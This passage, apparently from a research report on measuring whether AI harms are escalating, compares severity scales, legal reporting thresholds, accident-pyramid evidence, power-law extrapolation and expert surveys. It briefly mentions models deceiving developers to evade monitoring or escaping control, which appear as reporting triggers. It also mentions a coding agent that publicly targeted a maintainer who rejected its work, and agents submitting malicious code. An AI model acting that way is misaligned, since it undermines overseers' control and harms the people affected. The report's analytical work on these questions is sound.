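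Even a rough estimate of the share of incidents that are reported would help. Suppose reports triple from 100 in one year to 300 in a later year, and researchers know only that between 20% and 60% of incidents were reported in each year. There could have been anywhere from 167 to 500 incidents in the first year and from 500 to 1,500 in the second, so the true number might have stayed the same or grown as much as ninefold. If audits narrowed the range to between 30% and 40% in both years, growth would be between 2.25-fold and fourfold. Researchers could then be confident that incidents had at least doubled, and could divide the growth in incidents by the growth in use to find out whether the incident rate had risen.

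## Can one severity scale or legal threshold cover different harms?

Incidents can become less frequent while each one does more damage. To find out whether they are getting worse, researchers need a severity scale that different people would apply in the same way and that can compare unlike harms, such as a death and a stolen identity. The scale also needs a way to add small harms together, or ten thousand minor frauds will always rank below one large one.

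### The nuclear event scale

Nuclear regulators have had a common scale since 1990. The International Atomic Energy Agency's leaflet *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* describes seven levels, plus a level 0 for events with no safety significance. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". Each level is about ten times as severe as the one below.

Raters consider harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers that contain radiation, and failures of backup safety systems. An event gets the highest level it reaches on any of these. Failures of backup systems count only up to level 3, but raters can use them to classify an event that hurt nobody.

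The scale has limits as a model for AI. An event's rating is the highest level it reaches on any of three criteria, so an event that reaches level 3 on all three is still a level 3 event, and the method doesn't add small events together. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *INES Rating Information and User's Manual*, the scale's main purpose is to help experts, journalists and the public understand each other, not to produce statistics. Nuclear raters also deal mostly with one hazard, radiation, which they can measure in physical units, whereas fraud, fatal crashes and fake nude images share no such unit.

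### MIT's 13 kinds of harm

The closest equivalent for AI is the scale in the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, which covers every incident in the AI Incident Database. It has 13 kinds of harm, each with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Ten are based on Hoffmann and Frase's framework, including physical harm, financial loss, malicious content and loss of privacy. MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

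A language model assigns the ratings. In the original version, which Mylius (2025) described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, the model first summarised the news reports and listed the harms, then rated each harm using only that list. Mylius kept the articles out of the second step because their commentary had caused misclassifications.

Mylius estimated from spot checks that the tool's severity rating was one or two levels away from a human's for about 20% of incidents. A two-level error could cause a "substantial" harm to be rated "catastrophic". Errors were more common when the rating depended on a report's wording than when people could count the harm. MIT now considers the tool to agree with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, but it has not yet published the supporting study.

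Human experts may not agree very well either. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* compared how raters judged whether incidents matched a given topic. Average kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.56 between people for injuries from automated vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots. It was higher between the language model and people, at 0.69 and 0.81. But each topic had at most six pairs of human raters, and the paper treats the comparison only as a sanity check.

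People may find it harder to agree on how severe a harm is than on what kind of harm it is. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 AI incidents involving children and checked agreement between coders on a random 150. Agreement was acceptable on the kind of harm, but only moderate on "worst-case" flags.

A change of rater could create a false trend, whereas random errors would mostly make a real trend harder to see. If MIT switched to a language model that judged harms more harshly and used it only for new incidents, severity would seem to rise. To avoid this, MIT would have to rate the whole database again with each new model, which automation at least makes practical.

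Even a perfect rater could not use this scale to compare different kinds of harm. Mylius does not claim that level 3 for privacy is as bad as level 3 for physical harm. The "negligible" level also includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind, so a count of negligible psychological harms would combine those incidents with cases of mild distress.

Wide levels can also hide escalation. Saeri and colleagues drew on the same scale for their expert survey. In their version, "substantial" physical harm stops at 99 casualties and "severe" harm runs to a million deaths, so disasters could grow from 200 deaths to 200,000 without changing level. The financial levels, as the paper describes them, leave a gap between $10 billion, where "severe" ends, and $100 billion, where "catastrophic" starts. Saeri and colleagues also accept that outcomes at the same level may not be equally bad, and suggest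 that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with more than 100 million deaths instead of one million.

### Six levels with an exchange rate

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* links different harms much more explicitly. Its six levels are for people forecasting what an AI system might do, but researchers could also apply them to past events. The upper limit of each level, in deaths, comes from multiplying Fibonacci numbers. In this sequence each number is the sum of the previous two (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55 and so on), and F(8) is the eighth number, 21:

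upper limit of level n = F(8) × F(9) × … × F(n + 7)

Level 1 therefore ends at 21 deaths, level 2 at 21 × 34 = 714, and level 3 at 714 × 55 = 39,270. Each upper limit should be close to the point where the next level starts, and the paper's rounded figures for deaths match the formula throughout:

| Level | Upper limit from the formula | Starts at: deaths | Starts at: damage | Starts at: people out of work for a year |
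|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 21 | 1 | $10 million | 300 |
| 2, tragic | 714 | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 |
| 3, severe | 39,270 | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 |
| 4, devastating | 3,495,030 | 40,000 | $40 billion | 12 million |
| 5, extreme | 503,284,320 | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000 |
| 6, globally catastrophic | More than the world's population | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most people cannot earn enough to live |

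The steps grow from about 20-fold at the bottom to more than 140-fold at the top because, the authors argue, harm from AI can cascade through society. But they chose the sequence's starting point to produce practical levels, so the formula is not evidence about how AI harms grow.

At the first three levels, one death counts the same as $10 million in damage or about 300 people out of work for a year. Two entries at higher levels look like mistakes. At the same rates, level 4 should start at $400 billion, but the paper has $40 billion, and level 5 should start at about a billion people out of work, but the paper has 15,000. Read literally, the scale would put an AI system that left 20,000 people out of work at both level 2 and level 5. The top level starts at $400 trillion, which is only $800,000 per death. This may be deliberate, because $10 million per death would make it $5,000 trillion,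 far more than all the world's wealth.

An exchange rate makes it possible to add different harms. An accident that kills 15 people and causes $150 million in damage is at level 1 on both measures. At $10 million per death, the damage counts as another 15 deaths, and the total of 30 puts the accident at level 2. Many people would object to that rate, but they can see it, change it and recalculate the level. They can't do this for diplomatic crises or social unrest, which the paper describes only in words. The paper also warns that a single overall score would hide important differences between risks.

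### Why an average of levels can mislead

MIT's levels form an ordinal scale, which ranks harms without measuring how much worse each level is than the one before. Anyone who averages the levels has to assume the size of those differences, and that assumption can determine the result.

The invented figures below cover 100 incidents in each of two years. The first average uses equal steps between levels. The second uses the weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50 that Abraham and colleagues gave to driverless-car incidents, and the third uses tenfold steps, like the nuclear scale.

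| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average, equal steps | Average, weights 1, 3, 10, 50 | Average, tenfold steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 26.2 |
| Year 2 | 60 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 1.6 | 4.85 | 63.1 |

Three reasonable ways of weighting the same incidents give different changes in average severity. The average falls by 20% with equal steps, rises by 21% with the second set of weights and more than doubles with tenfold steps.

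Before choosing weights, researchers can check whether the choice would change the direction of the trend. If the share of incidents at or above each level has risen, average severity has risen under any weights that increase with the level. Here the share at level 2 or above fell from 80% to 40%, while the share at level 4 rose from zero to 5%, so the direction of the trend depends on how much worse level 4 is than the levels below it.

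### Two measures based on ranks

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid choosing weights by using only the order of the levels. They worked with 816 expert annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, another public collection. They ranked nine groups of victims rather than types of injury, with artists and content creators at the bottom and the general public at the top.

For each kind of harm, they drew a curve that starts with the lowest-ranked victims. The horizontal axis shows the share of annotations covered so far, and the vertical axis shows the rank reached, divided by the number of ranks. Their score, AIH, is the area under the curve. A group's contribution to the area is its share of the annotations multiplied by the average height of the curve over that stretch. Adding these up gives:

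AIH = (average rank − 0.5) ÷ number of ranks

Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, or an average rank of about 8.2 out of 9. Financial and business harms scored lowest, at 0.51, or an average rank of about 5.1.

Vei and colleagues argue that the AIH score makes no assumption about the distance between levels. But averaging ranks treats every step as equal, so the score has the same weakness as the first average in the table above. On a five-level scale, those invented incidents would score 0.30 in the first year and 0.22 in the second, even though five of the second year's incidents were severe.

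Ranking victims creates a further problem, because an artist's death would count for less than a minor nuisance to the general public. Vei and colleagues call their order illustrative and let users supply their own. The score for political and economic harms could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86 depending on the order. They found that random changes to the order made little difference, but they tested at most five swaps, each between two neighbouring groups.

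*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) instead used MIT's ratings of 1,498 incidents, each rated separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm. For each of ten kinds of harm, the paper counted the incidents at each level of the three ratings, then calculated how unevenly the counts were spread across the levels. It did this with a Lorenz zonoid, which extends the Lorenz curve to several measurements at once. A Lorenz curve shows how unevenly something is shared out, such as income among households.

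On the main index, environmental harm ranked highest (0.4612) and malicious content ranked lowest (0.3592). The AIH scores for direct harm had the opposite order, with malicious content highest and environmental harm lowest.

Environmental harm came first because the incidents in the database hardly ever caused any, so almost all of them had the lowest positive rating for it. If every incident had that rating for direct, indirect and inferred harm, the index would be about 0.462, almost exactly the score that environmental harm received. The index would be the same if every incident were rated catastrophic, because the calculation ignores the order of the levels.

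Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not by itself mean greater severity, though they suggest that the categories with the highest values may deserve closer attention. Neither measure can compare a death with a privacy breach. Both use shares of incidents, so the scores would stay the same if the number of incidents at every level doubled.

### Reporting thresholds in law

Laws usually avoid averages by setting a threshold, so that a company only has to work out whether an event crosses it. California's law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

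- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

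The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027 the state will publish anonymised annual summaries.

How severe an incident must be before the developer has to report it depends on the kind of incident. A single injury is enough if the developer has lost control of the model. But if criminals used a model to attack a hospital and 40 patients died, the developer would probably not have to report it, because the law defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

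Small changes in wording can also change which losses count toward the financial threshold. The California Assembly committee analysed a draft that excluded falls in share value. The enacted text has no such exclusion and defines property as "tangible or intangible", so a stock-market loss could arguably count.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds as California. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) call the act an important step but argue that rules based on computing power can't account for AI agents. They would consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can operate. They also warn that the act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

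The EU AI Act has a much lower threshold for deaths. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property or the environment. A breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights also counts, but this category is the hardest to apply. If a company's hiring software may have discriminated against thousands of applicants, its staff would have to answer a difficult legal question to know whether to report it.

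The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers computer failures at financial firms, whether or not AI is involved. Its detailed rules set numerical thresholds for several kinds of harm, including more than 100,000 affected clients, more than two hours of downtime for a critical service and more than €100,000 in costs. A failure that affects a critical service generally counts as major if it crosses at least two thresholds. Regulators can therefore combine unlike harms without deciding how many euros an hour of downtime is worth. DORA also has a rule for combining failures that occur within six months and have the same apparent root cause.

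### Testing the criteria on ten incidents

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, tested how well rules like these would work on real events. They reviewed the laws as they stood in April 2026, along with rules from other industries, and reduced 27 possible considerations to eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response:

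1. AI was involved in causing the event.
2. The event is within scope, which may exclude military uses.
3. It meets a condition for immediate escalation, such as a model evading its developer's control.
4. It is part of a pattern of related events.
5. The harm is severe enough for its kind.
6. It could spread across borders.
7. Some of the harm may be irreversible.
8. It is a near miss or a warning of worse to come.

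An assessor works through a flowchart to decide whether to escalate the incident, send other countries an alert, or take no international action. Gomez and colleagues applied the flowchart to ten documented cases, then varied details such as the number of countries affected to see when the outcome would change.

| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
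| Users of Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, including minors | Escalate |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence used AI to mass-produce fake news | Escalate |
| A network of more than 280 websites planted Russian propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left about 1.5 million access tokens exposed | Alert |
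| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot in which the role of AI was unconfirmed | No action |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | No action |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | No action |

The Grok images and the psychological harm are both clusters of many small cases. They passed the severity check, although neither reached level 4 in any single category. They seem to have missed level 4 mainly because the categories did not fit. Gomez and colleagues used MIT's classification, which at the time had no category for psychological harm or for child sexual exploitation. They concluded that existing scales lack adequate categories for psychological harm and manipulation. MIT has since added both categories,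 so repeating the test might produce higher ratings.

The result is still awkward for the framework, which treats level 4 as enough for escalation in any sector. If neither cluster reached that level, the team must have escalated because of the harms taken together, and another team might have combined them differently.

### Unconfirmed harm and grouped incidents

Gomez and colleagues found that rules that require confirmed harm can take effect too late. If thieves copied the weights of a powerful model in January and used it to help make a weapon that injured people in June, the theft would become reportable under the California law's first trigger only once someone was hurt. The developer would know about the theft but might never hear about the injuries, and the hospital that treated the victims would not know about the theft.

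They therefore propose escalating immediately, without waiting for harm, when a model that could greatly help people to cause harm is stolen, when a model escapes its developer's control, or when a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. These triggers would give earlier warning but also more false alarms, because it is much harder to judge how dangerous a stolen model might be than to confirm a death.

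Rules that assess incidents one at a time can miss harm that is serious only in total. Gomez and colleagues would therefore group incidents that occur within a set period and either share a technical cause, setting or adversary, or involve similar behaviour across models.

The grouping rule then strongly affects the severity rating. If ten companies' chatbots give 5,000 people wrong medical advice, an assessor could count 5,000 minor incidents, ten moderate ones or one serious one. A broad enough rule could make almost any common fault count as a disaster, but a narrow one would miss real patterns, especially as each company can see only its own users. In the case of the propaganda websites, an audit found that ten major chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time, but no developer's systems had detected the campaign.

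Severity also depends on who is harmed. A chatbot that encourages a delusion may do far more damage to someone with psychosis than to another user. Gomez and colleagues want scales to adjust for this. They note that some developers already try to detect users' ages and signs of mental illness, but that this information is not used in severity ratings.

The test exposes gaps in the rules better than it shows how often the framework works. Gomez and colleagues chose the cases and applied their own criteria, and they acknowledge that other assessors might judge the cases differently. They included some cases to test exclusions, so the five escalations out of ten are not a success rate. The ten cases are also not fully separate, because the two Russian ones share an entry in the AI Incident Database.

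### Raters, categories and a rule for adding harms

Independent raters could test whether a scale is consistent enough to show escalation. For example, five teams could rate the same 300 incidents from different years, in random order and with the dates removed. They would probably disagree about many individual cases, but it would matter more whether all five found the same trend, because a scale can be unreliable for single incidents and still show a change across hundreds.

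The teams would also need agreed categories. Matias and Zhang point out that no standards exist for AI incidents, and without them two countries could classify the same event differently. When researchers add a category, they also need to apply it to old incidents. Otherwise, a new category for psychological harm would make such harm appear to have begun in the year they added it.

Finally, researchers should choose a rule for adding harms before they see the results. They could use an exchange rate, as the six-level scale does, or count how many thresholds an event crosses, as DORA does. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that any scale covering such different harms involves value judgements, and that thresholds tend to favour harms that are easy to count. No experiment can find the correct exchange rate between deaths and lost privacy, but researchers can check whether their conclusion depends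 on the rate they choose. If deaths, fraud and privacy breaches all increase, total harm has risen at any exchange rate. But if deaths fall while fraud rises, people who weigh the two differently may disagree about whether AI harms are escalating, however good the data are.

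## Do small harms predict how large the worst will be?

Nearly all the AI incidents that researchers can measure are small, whichever severity scale they use. To estimate the risk of a catastrophe from these incidents, researchers have to rely on one of two claims. The first is that many small accidents mean a large one is on its way. The second is that researchers can work out roughly how often to expect a loss of $10 billion from how often losses of $1 million and $10 million occur. These claims can lead to different conclusions, because a company might have very few accidents, yet their sizes could imply that the next one may be enormous.

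### The accident pyramid

The claim about counts goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. Wright's doctoral thesis, *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (2002), describes how he reached it. Heinrich estimated that of every 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a disabling injury. Safety managers usually draw these numbers as a pyramid with the disabling injury at the top. Heinrich also classified the causes of about 50,000 accidents and found much the same causes at every level. If he was right, managers could prevent the worst accidents by dealing with the causes of minor ones.

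Later researchers found pyramids with other proportions. Frank Bird, who analysed 1.75 million reports from 297 companies, counted 600 incidents with no visible damage, 30 with property damage and 10 minor injuries for each serious injury. A German study estimated 70,000 near accidents for every death. The proportions depend on what researchers count and on the type of work, since a steel erector who slips is in much more danger than an office worker who does.

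A ratio also doesn't show that reducing small accidents would reduce large ones. The invented figures below are for a factory whose accidents match Heinrich's ratio exactly.

| | No injury | Minor injury | Disabling injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips and trips | 270 | 28 | 0.1 |
| Electrical faults | 30 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 300 | 29 | 1 |

If the factory prevented every slip and trip, its accidents would fall by 90% but its disabling injuries by only 10%.

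The 1980 edition of Heinrich's own book, which two co-authors completed after his death, made this objection. It reported that electricity caused 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of temporary injuries. Handling materials caused 25% of temporary total disabilities but 6% of deaths and permanent total disabilities. However, these categories describe types of accident, and a deeper cause such as poor training might lead to both electric shocks and sprained backs. Wright argues that most supposed tests of Heinrich's theory compared how often accidents happened, when they should have compared the causes of accidents.

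### What later tests found

Wright directly compared the causes of 240 incidents at one British railway company. Some had killed or injured people, some had only damaged property and the rest were near misses. She checked each incident for 21 possible causes, and only three differed significantly in frequency between the levels of severity: errors from lack of knowledge, poor training and faulty procedures. She calls this qualified support for a common cause, but 240 incidents may be too few to reveal moderate differences in the other 18. In *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007) also found that accidents and near misses had the same pattern of causes, this time among Dutch trains that had passed a red signal.

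The result was different at chemical plants, where a 1993 study cited by Wright found little or no correlation between injuries that kept people off work and leaks of dangerous substances. At one Dutch plant, nearly all such injuries happened while people were doing things like walking around the site or using the stairs. A manager who halved those injuries would have learned almost nothing about the chance of an explosion.

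The largest test covers 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. Yorio and Moore (2018) reviewed earlier research in their peer-reviewed paper *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle* and found it divided over whether minor and fatal accidents share causes. They then tested whether a mine's lesser incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. The table shows how much each additional incident multiplied the odds of a death.

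| Additional incident | On its own | Allowing for hours worked and other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (may be chance) |
| Less serious reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (may be chance) |
| Reportable event with no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Mines where people work more hours have more incidents of every kind, which explains much of the apparent predictive power in the first column. The remaining link is real but small, except for permanently disabling injuries. Less serious injuries predicted deaths slightly better than injuries with lost days did, the opposite of what a neat pyramid would imply.

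Yorio and Moore conclude that no fixed ratio links minor incidents to deaths. They expect that fewer minor incidents would mean fewer deaths, but by an unknown proportion. They calculate that about 83 events without injury predict the same increase in the odds of a death as one permanently disabling injury. But in their model each event without injury multiplies the odds by 1.08, so about 25 would be enough (1.08²⁵ is roughly 6.8, the multiplier for a disabling injury). With a second set of figures from their paper, 16 would be enough.

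### Shared causes

About three-quarters of the mines' no-injury events were falls of rock from the roof or the working face. The same fall would kill a miner standing underneath, so it makes sense that these events would predict deaths. Small accidents predict large ones when both have the same cause and the proportion that turns serious stays roughly constant. The safety researcher Andrew Hale therefore proposed a separate pyramid for each type of event, as Wright describes. Each pyramid would include only the near misses that could have become that kind of disaster.

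Some AI harms probably meet the first condition. The fault that leads a chatbot to invent a refund policy may also lead it to invent a drug dose, so frequent harmless inventions are a reason to expect a harmful one. But such inventions are very weak evidence of whether someone will use AI to design a virus.

The second condition is harder to meet. On a railway, whether a train that passes a red signal hits anything depends largely on the track layout at that spot, which has nothing to do with why the driver missed the signal. An AI agent's errors likewise do more damage where the stakes are higher. As companies give agents more access, the same number of errors will produce more disasters, so an estimate based on last year's ratio will be too low.

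### Power laws and the exponent

The claim about sizes needs a formula for how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. A common choice for heavy-tailed harms is a power law:

P(X > x) = (x/x_min)^(−m)

Here X is the size of an event, x_min is the smallest size at which the pattern holds, and P(X > x) is the chance that an event is larger than x. The exponent m sets how fast large events become rare. An event ten times larger is 10^m times rarer, whether the sizes compared are $1 million and $10 million or $1 billion and $10 billion.

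Suppose AI caused 1,000 losses of at least $100,000 every year. In the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, the financial threshold for a catastrophe is a loss of $100 billion, which is a million times $100,000.

| | m = 0.7 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times larger | 5 times rarer | 10 times rarer | 100 times rarer |
| A thousand times larger | 126 times rarer | 1,000 times rarer | 1 million times rarer |
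| A million times larger | 16,000 times rarer | 1 million times rarer | 1 trillion times rarer |
| Average wait for a $100 billion loss | 16 years | 1,000 years | 1 billion years |

The number of small losses is the same in every column. Someone who knew that number exactly, but not whether m was 0.7 or 2, could not tell whether to expect a catastrophe within a working lifetime or practically never.

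The exponent also determines whether the average of past losses is a useful guide to future ones. If m is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average, so the average recorded loss tends to keep rising as the record gets longer, because eventually one event is far larger than all the earlier ones. If m is between 1 and 2, the average is finite but the variance is infinite, so a few years of data can still be badly misleading. Real losses can't exceed the world's total wealth, so the formula must stop applying above some size, but that size may be far larger than the largest loss on record.

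### Losses from nuclear accidents

Nuclear engineers have long estimated the risk of rare accidents by drawing a tree of possible failures, such as a pump stopping and then its backup failing, and combining the probabilities along each branch. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2018), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, compared such predictions with 99 events at nuclear facilities that had each killed someone or caused more than $50,000 in damage.

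The losses followed a power law with m of about 0.7 ± 0.1 and no visible upper limit. Losses above $1 billion were about 100 times as frequent as the safety analyses had predicted, because in those analyses the frequency of losses fell very steeply beyond that size. Sornette and colleagues call the predicted losses "bounded", meaning that their average and variance are finite, not that there is a maximum loss.

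They suggest that the analyses underestimated how failures cascade. In their model, an accident at any stage has a probability β of getting worse, and each further stage does Λ times as much damage as the one before. Reaching n more stages has a probability of β^n and multiplies the damage by about Λ^n, which produces a power law with

m = |ln β| ÷ ln Λ

Fitting the safety analyses gives a β of 0.90 and a Λ of 1.05, and so an m of 2.2. Fitting the real losses gives 0.95 and 1.10, and so an m of 0.54, which is somewhat below the direct estimate of 0.7 but consistent with it given the margins of error. An accident ten times larger is about 140 times rarer with the first pair of values but only about 3.5 times rarer with the second, so small errors about each stage produce a large error about the worst case.

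Safety improvements reduced the number of nuclear accidents but not the proportion that became very large. Accidents averaged 3.6 a year between Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and slightly over two a year afterwards. Sornette and colleagues call this a fall of roughly 70%, but their own rates imply about 40%. The distribution of losses did not change significantly. If AI followed the same pattern, a fall in the incident rate would reduce the rate of catastrophes only by the same proportion, and the average loss per incident would not change.

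The nuclear result has weaknesses too. The database comes largely from archives and news reports and mixes many kinds of facility, and the predictions date mainly from the 1970s. Sornette and colleagues warn that the data are too unreliable to support policy recommendations. Still, for losses above about $30 million, m stayed close to 0.7 in each of the five periods into which they split the events.

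### Why AI records can't yet support an extrapolation

A power law needs sizes in dollars, deaths or another unit, and most AI incidents have only a severity level. Even with exact sizes, there would be too few large ones. The standard estimate of m from n events is

m = n ÷ (sum of ln(x/x_min) over all n events)

and its standard error is about m/√n. With ten severe losses and an estimate of 0.7, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.27 to 1.13. An event a million times larger would then be somewhere between 40 times and 6 million times rarer.

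Selective reporting also changes the estimate. Suppose the true m is 1, but an incident ten times larger is twice as likely to reach a database. The recorded incidents would then have an m of about 0.7. Over six orders of magnitude, this would make catastrophes look about 60 times more common, relative to small incidents, than they are. Confidential settlements of the largest claims would instead raise the estimate of m. Nobody knows which effect is stronger for AI.

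AI systems also keep changing, so an estimate that combines chatbots from 2023 with agents from 2026 doesn't describe either one accurately. Limited evidence suggests that losses per incident are growing, so the older data may already understate current losses. In the nuclear industry, researchers could at least check that the pattern held for decades.

The last problem is that the worst AI harms may come about in ways that have nothing in common with past incidents, and more data of the same kind would not solve it. Thousands of chatbot errors and fraud losses might fit a power law closely and still contain no information about an engineered pandemic or an AI takeover. Extrapolating from them would also underestimate the worst harms if harm jumped suddenly once a system passed some threshold. It could instead overestimate them, because there may be no possible mechanism for the catastrophe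 it predicts.

### Borrowing a distribution from a similar risk

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes a way to start without AI data. Researchers take the distribution of failures from a similar process that doesn't use AI, then add a small chance of something much worse:

F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) × F_old(t) + ε × F_extreme(t)

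Each F gives the chance that a loss or delay is no larger than t. With probability 1 − ε, the AI fails like the older system, and with probability ε, the failure comes from a heavy-tailed distribution. In Perrier's example, AI-driven robots replace conventional ones in a warehouse. Data on the conventional robots supply F_old, and experts choose ε and how heavy the extreme tail is.

Suppose AI agents that pay invoices make a million errors a year, and human clerks' errors in the same job almost never cost more than $10,000. Experts set ε at one in a thousand and use a power law for the extreme errors, starting at $10,000. If they set m to 0.7, the model predicts about eight losses above $10 million a year. If they set it to 2, the model predicts one every thousand years. Both figures depend almost entirely on the experts' guess about the tail, rather than on the data borrowed from human clerks.

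Perrier expects researchers to revise these guesses as AI data arrive. An alternative version starts with the old distribution unchanged, re-estimates it from the AI's own record and tests whether it still fits. With either version, researchers should learn quickly about ordinary failures but slowly about extreme ones. If ε is one in a thousand, the first thousand errors will include one extreme error on average, but there is a 37% chance that they include none.

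The method also assumes that the older process is a good match for the AI's everyday failures, and that experts can judge how much worse the rare failures are. These assumptions are reasonable for a warehouse, and Perrier demonstrates the approach on a simulated delivery business. It is much less clear which older process to use for an AI that deliberately evades its operators. The proposal is most useful for showing businesses which assumptions their risk estimates depend on.

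### Asking experts instead

If the tail depends on expert judgement anyway, researchers can ask experts about catastrophe directly. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three.

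For each of 24 risks in which they had expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among the five levels of severity. They did so once on the assumption that current practices continue until 2030, and again on the assumption that governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under current practices:

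| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, current practices | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
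| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

With practical efforts, five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed at 5% or more. Three of the five are in the table. The other two are environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

The ranges in brackets show the uncertainty in the group's average, not how much individual experts disagreed. If 30 experts gave a risk a 2% chance of catastrophe and ten gave it 74%, the average would be 20%, although no expert's estimate was close to that. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the extremes. Typical estimates of expected harm clustered around "substantial", the middle level, but the experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe.

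Combining the percentages would also be a mistake, because the risks overlap and may share causes. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The survey did not include a question about the combined probability.

The estimates may be too high. Specialists in a danger often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a long survey about it. Only experts who claimed knowledge of a risk rated it, and their number ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that nobody can explain. Saeri and colleagues say that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but a 20% estimate would meet that standard even if the platforms' figure were 2%. They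 describe their figures as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

Experts have an advantage over a fitted curve because they can consider mechanisms that have never caused harm. But they disagreed more about risks such as misaligned AI and dangerous capabilities, which have no historical rates to anchor an estimate. Their judgement is therefore least reliable for the risks on which past incidents offer almost no guidance. Their answers are a reason to take catastrophe seriously, but the exact percentages should carry little weight.

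### Data that would make extrapolation credible

Extrapolation would be most credible for one mechanism at a time, such as unauthorised payments by AI agents. Insurers or payment companies could record every loss above a fixed dollar amount, whether or not it reached the news. They would also need to record the number of payments, the cause of each error and whatever stopped it from getting worse. Researchers could then group errors by cause and see whether the share that turned serious was changing.

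Researchers would need about 200 such losses to estimate an m of 0.7 to within 0.1. Even that precision would leave the average wait for a $100 billion loss in the earlier example between four and 63 years. The same uncertainty matters much less for a loss only ten times larger than those on record, because such a loss would be between four and six times rarer. Researchers could therefore make useful estimates of the frequency of losses slightly larger than the largest on record long before they could do so for a catastrophe.

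They should then test the pattern on losses they didn't use to find it. For example, they could fit m to payments by one generation of agents and predict how many losses above $10 million the next generation will cause. If the predictions held through several generations and large increases in the agents' spending limits, insurers would have good reason to rely on them. The experts' forecasts allow a similar check because the survey also asked about harms below the catastrophic level. By 2030, enough of those harms may have occurred to show whether the experts were generally too pessimistic or too optimistic.

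## Do near misses and test results show that harm is coming?

Large AI losses are too rare to support a good estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Near misses and failed safety tests are much more common, and they happen before anyone is badly hurt. Airlines learn from near misses by collecting reports of planes that came too close together. But airlines also know how many flights they operate, and investigators can usually work out how close the planes came to colliding. AI researchers rarely know how often a system was used or how close an incident came to causing serious harm.

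The same near miss can support opposite conclusions. If an AI agent submits malicious code to a software project and a volunteer rejects it, one reader will conclude that agents are dangerous and another that human review works. To decide between these conclusions, researchers would need to know how often agents submit malicious code and how often reviewers miss it.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

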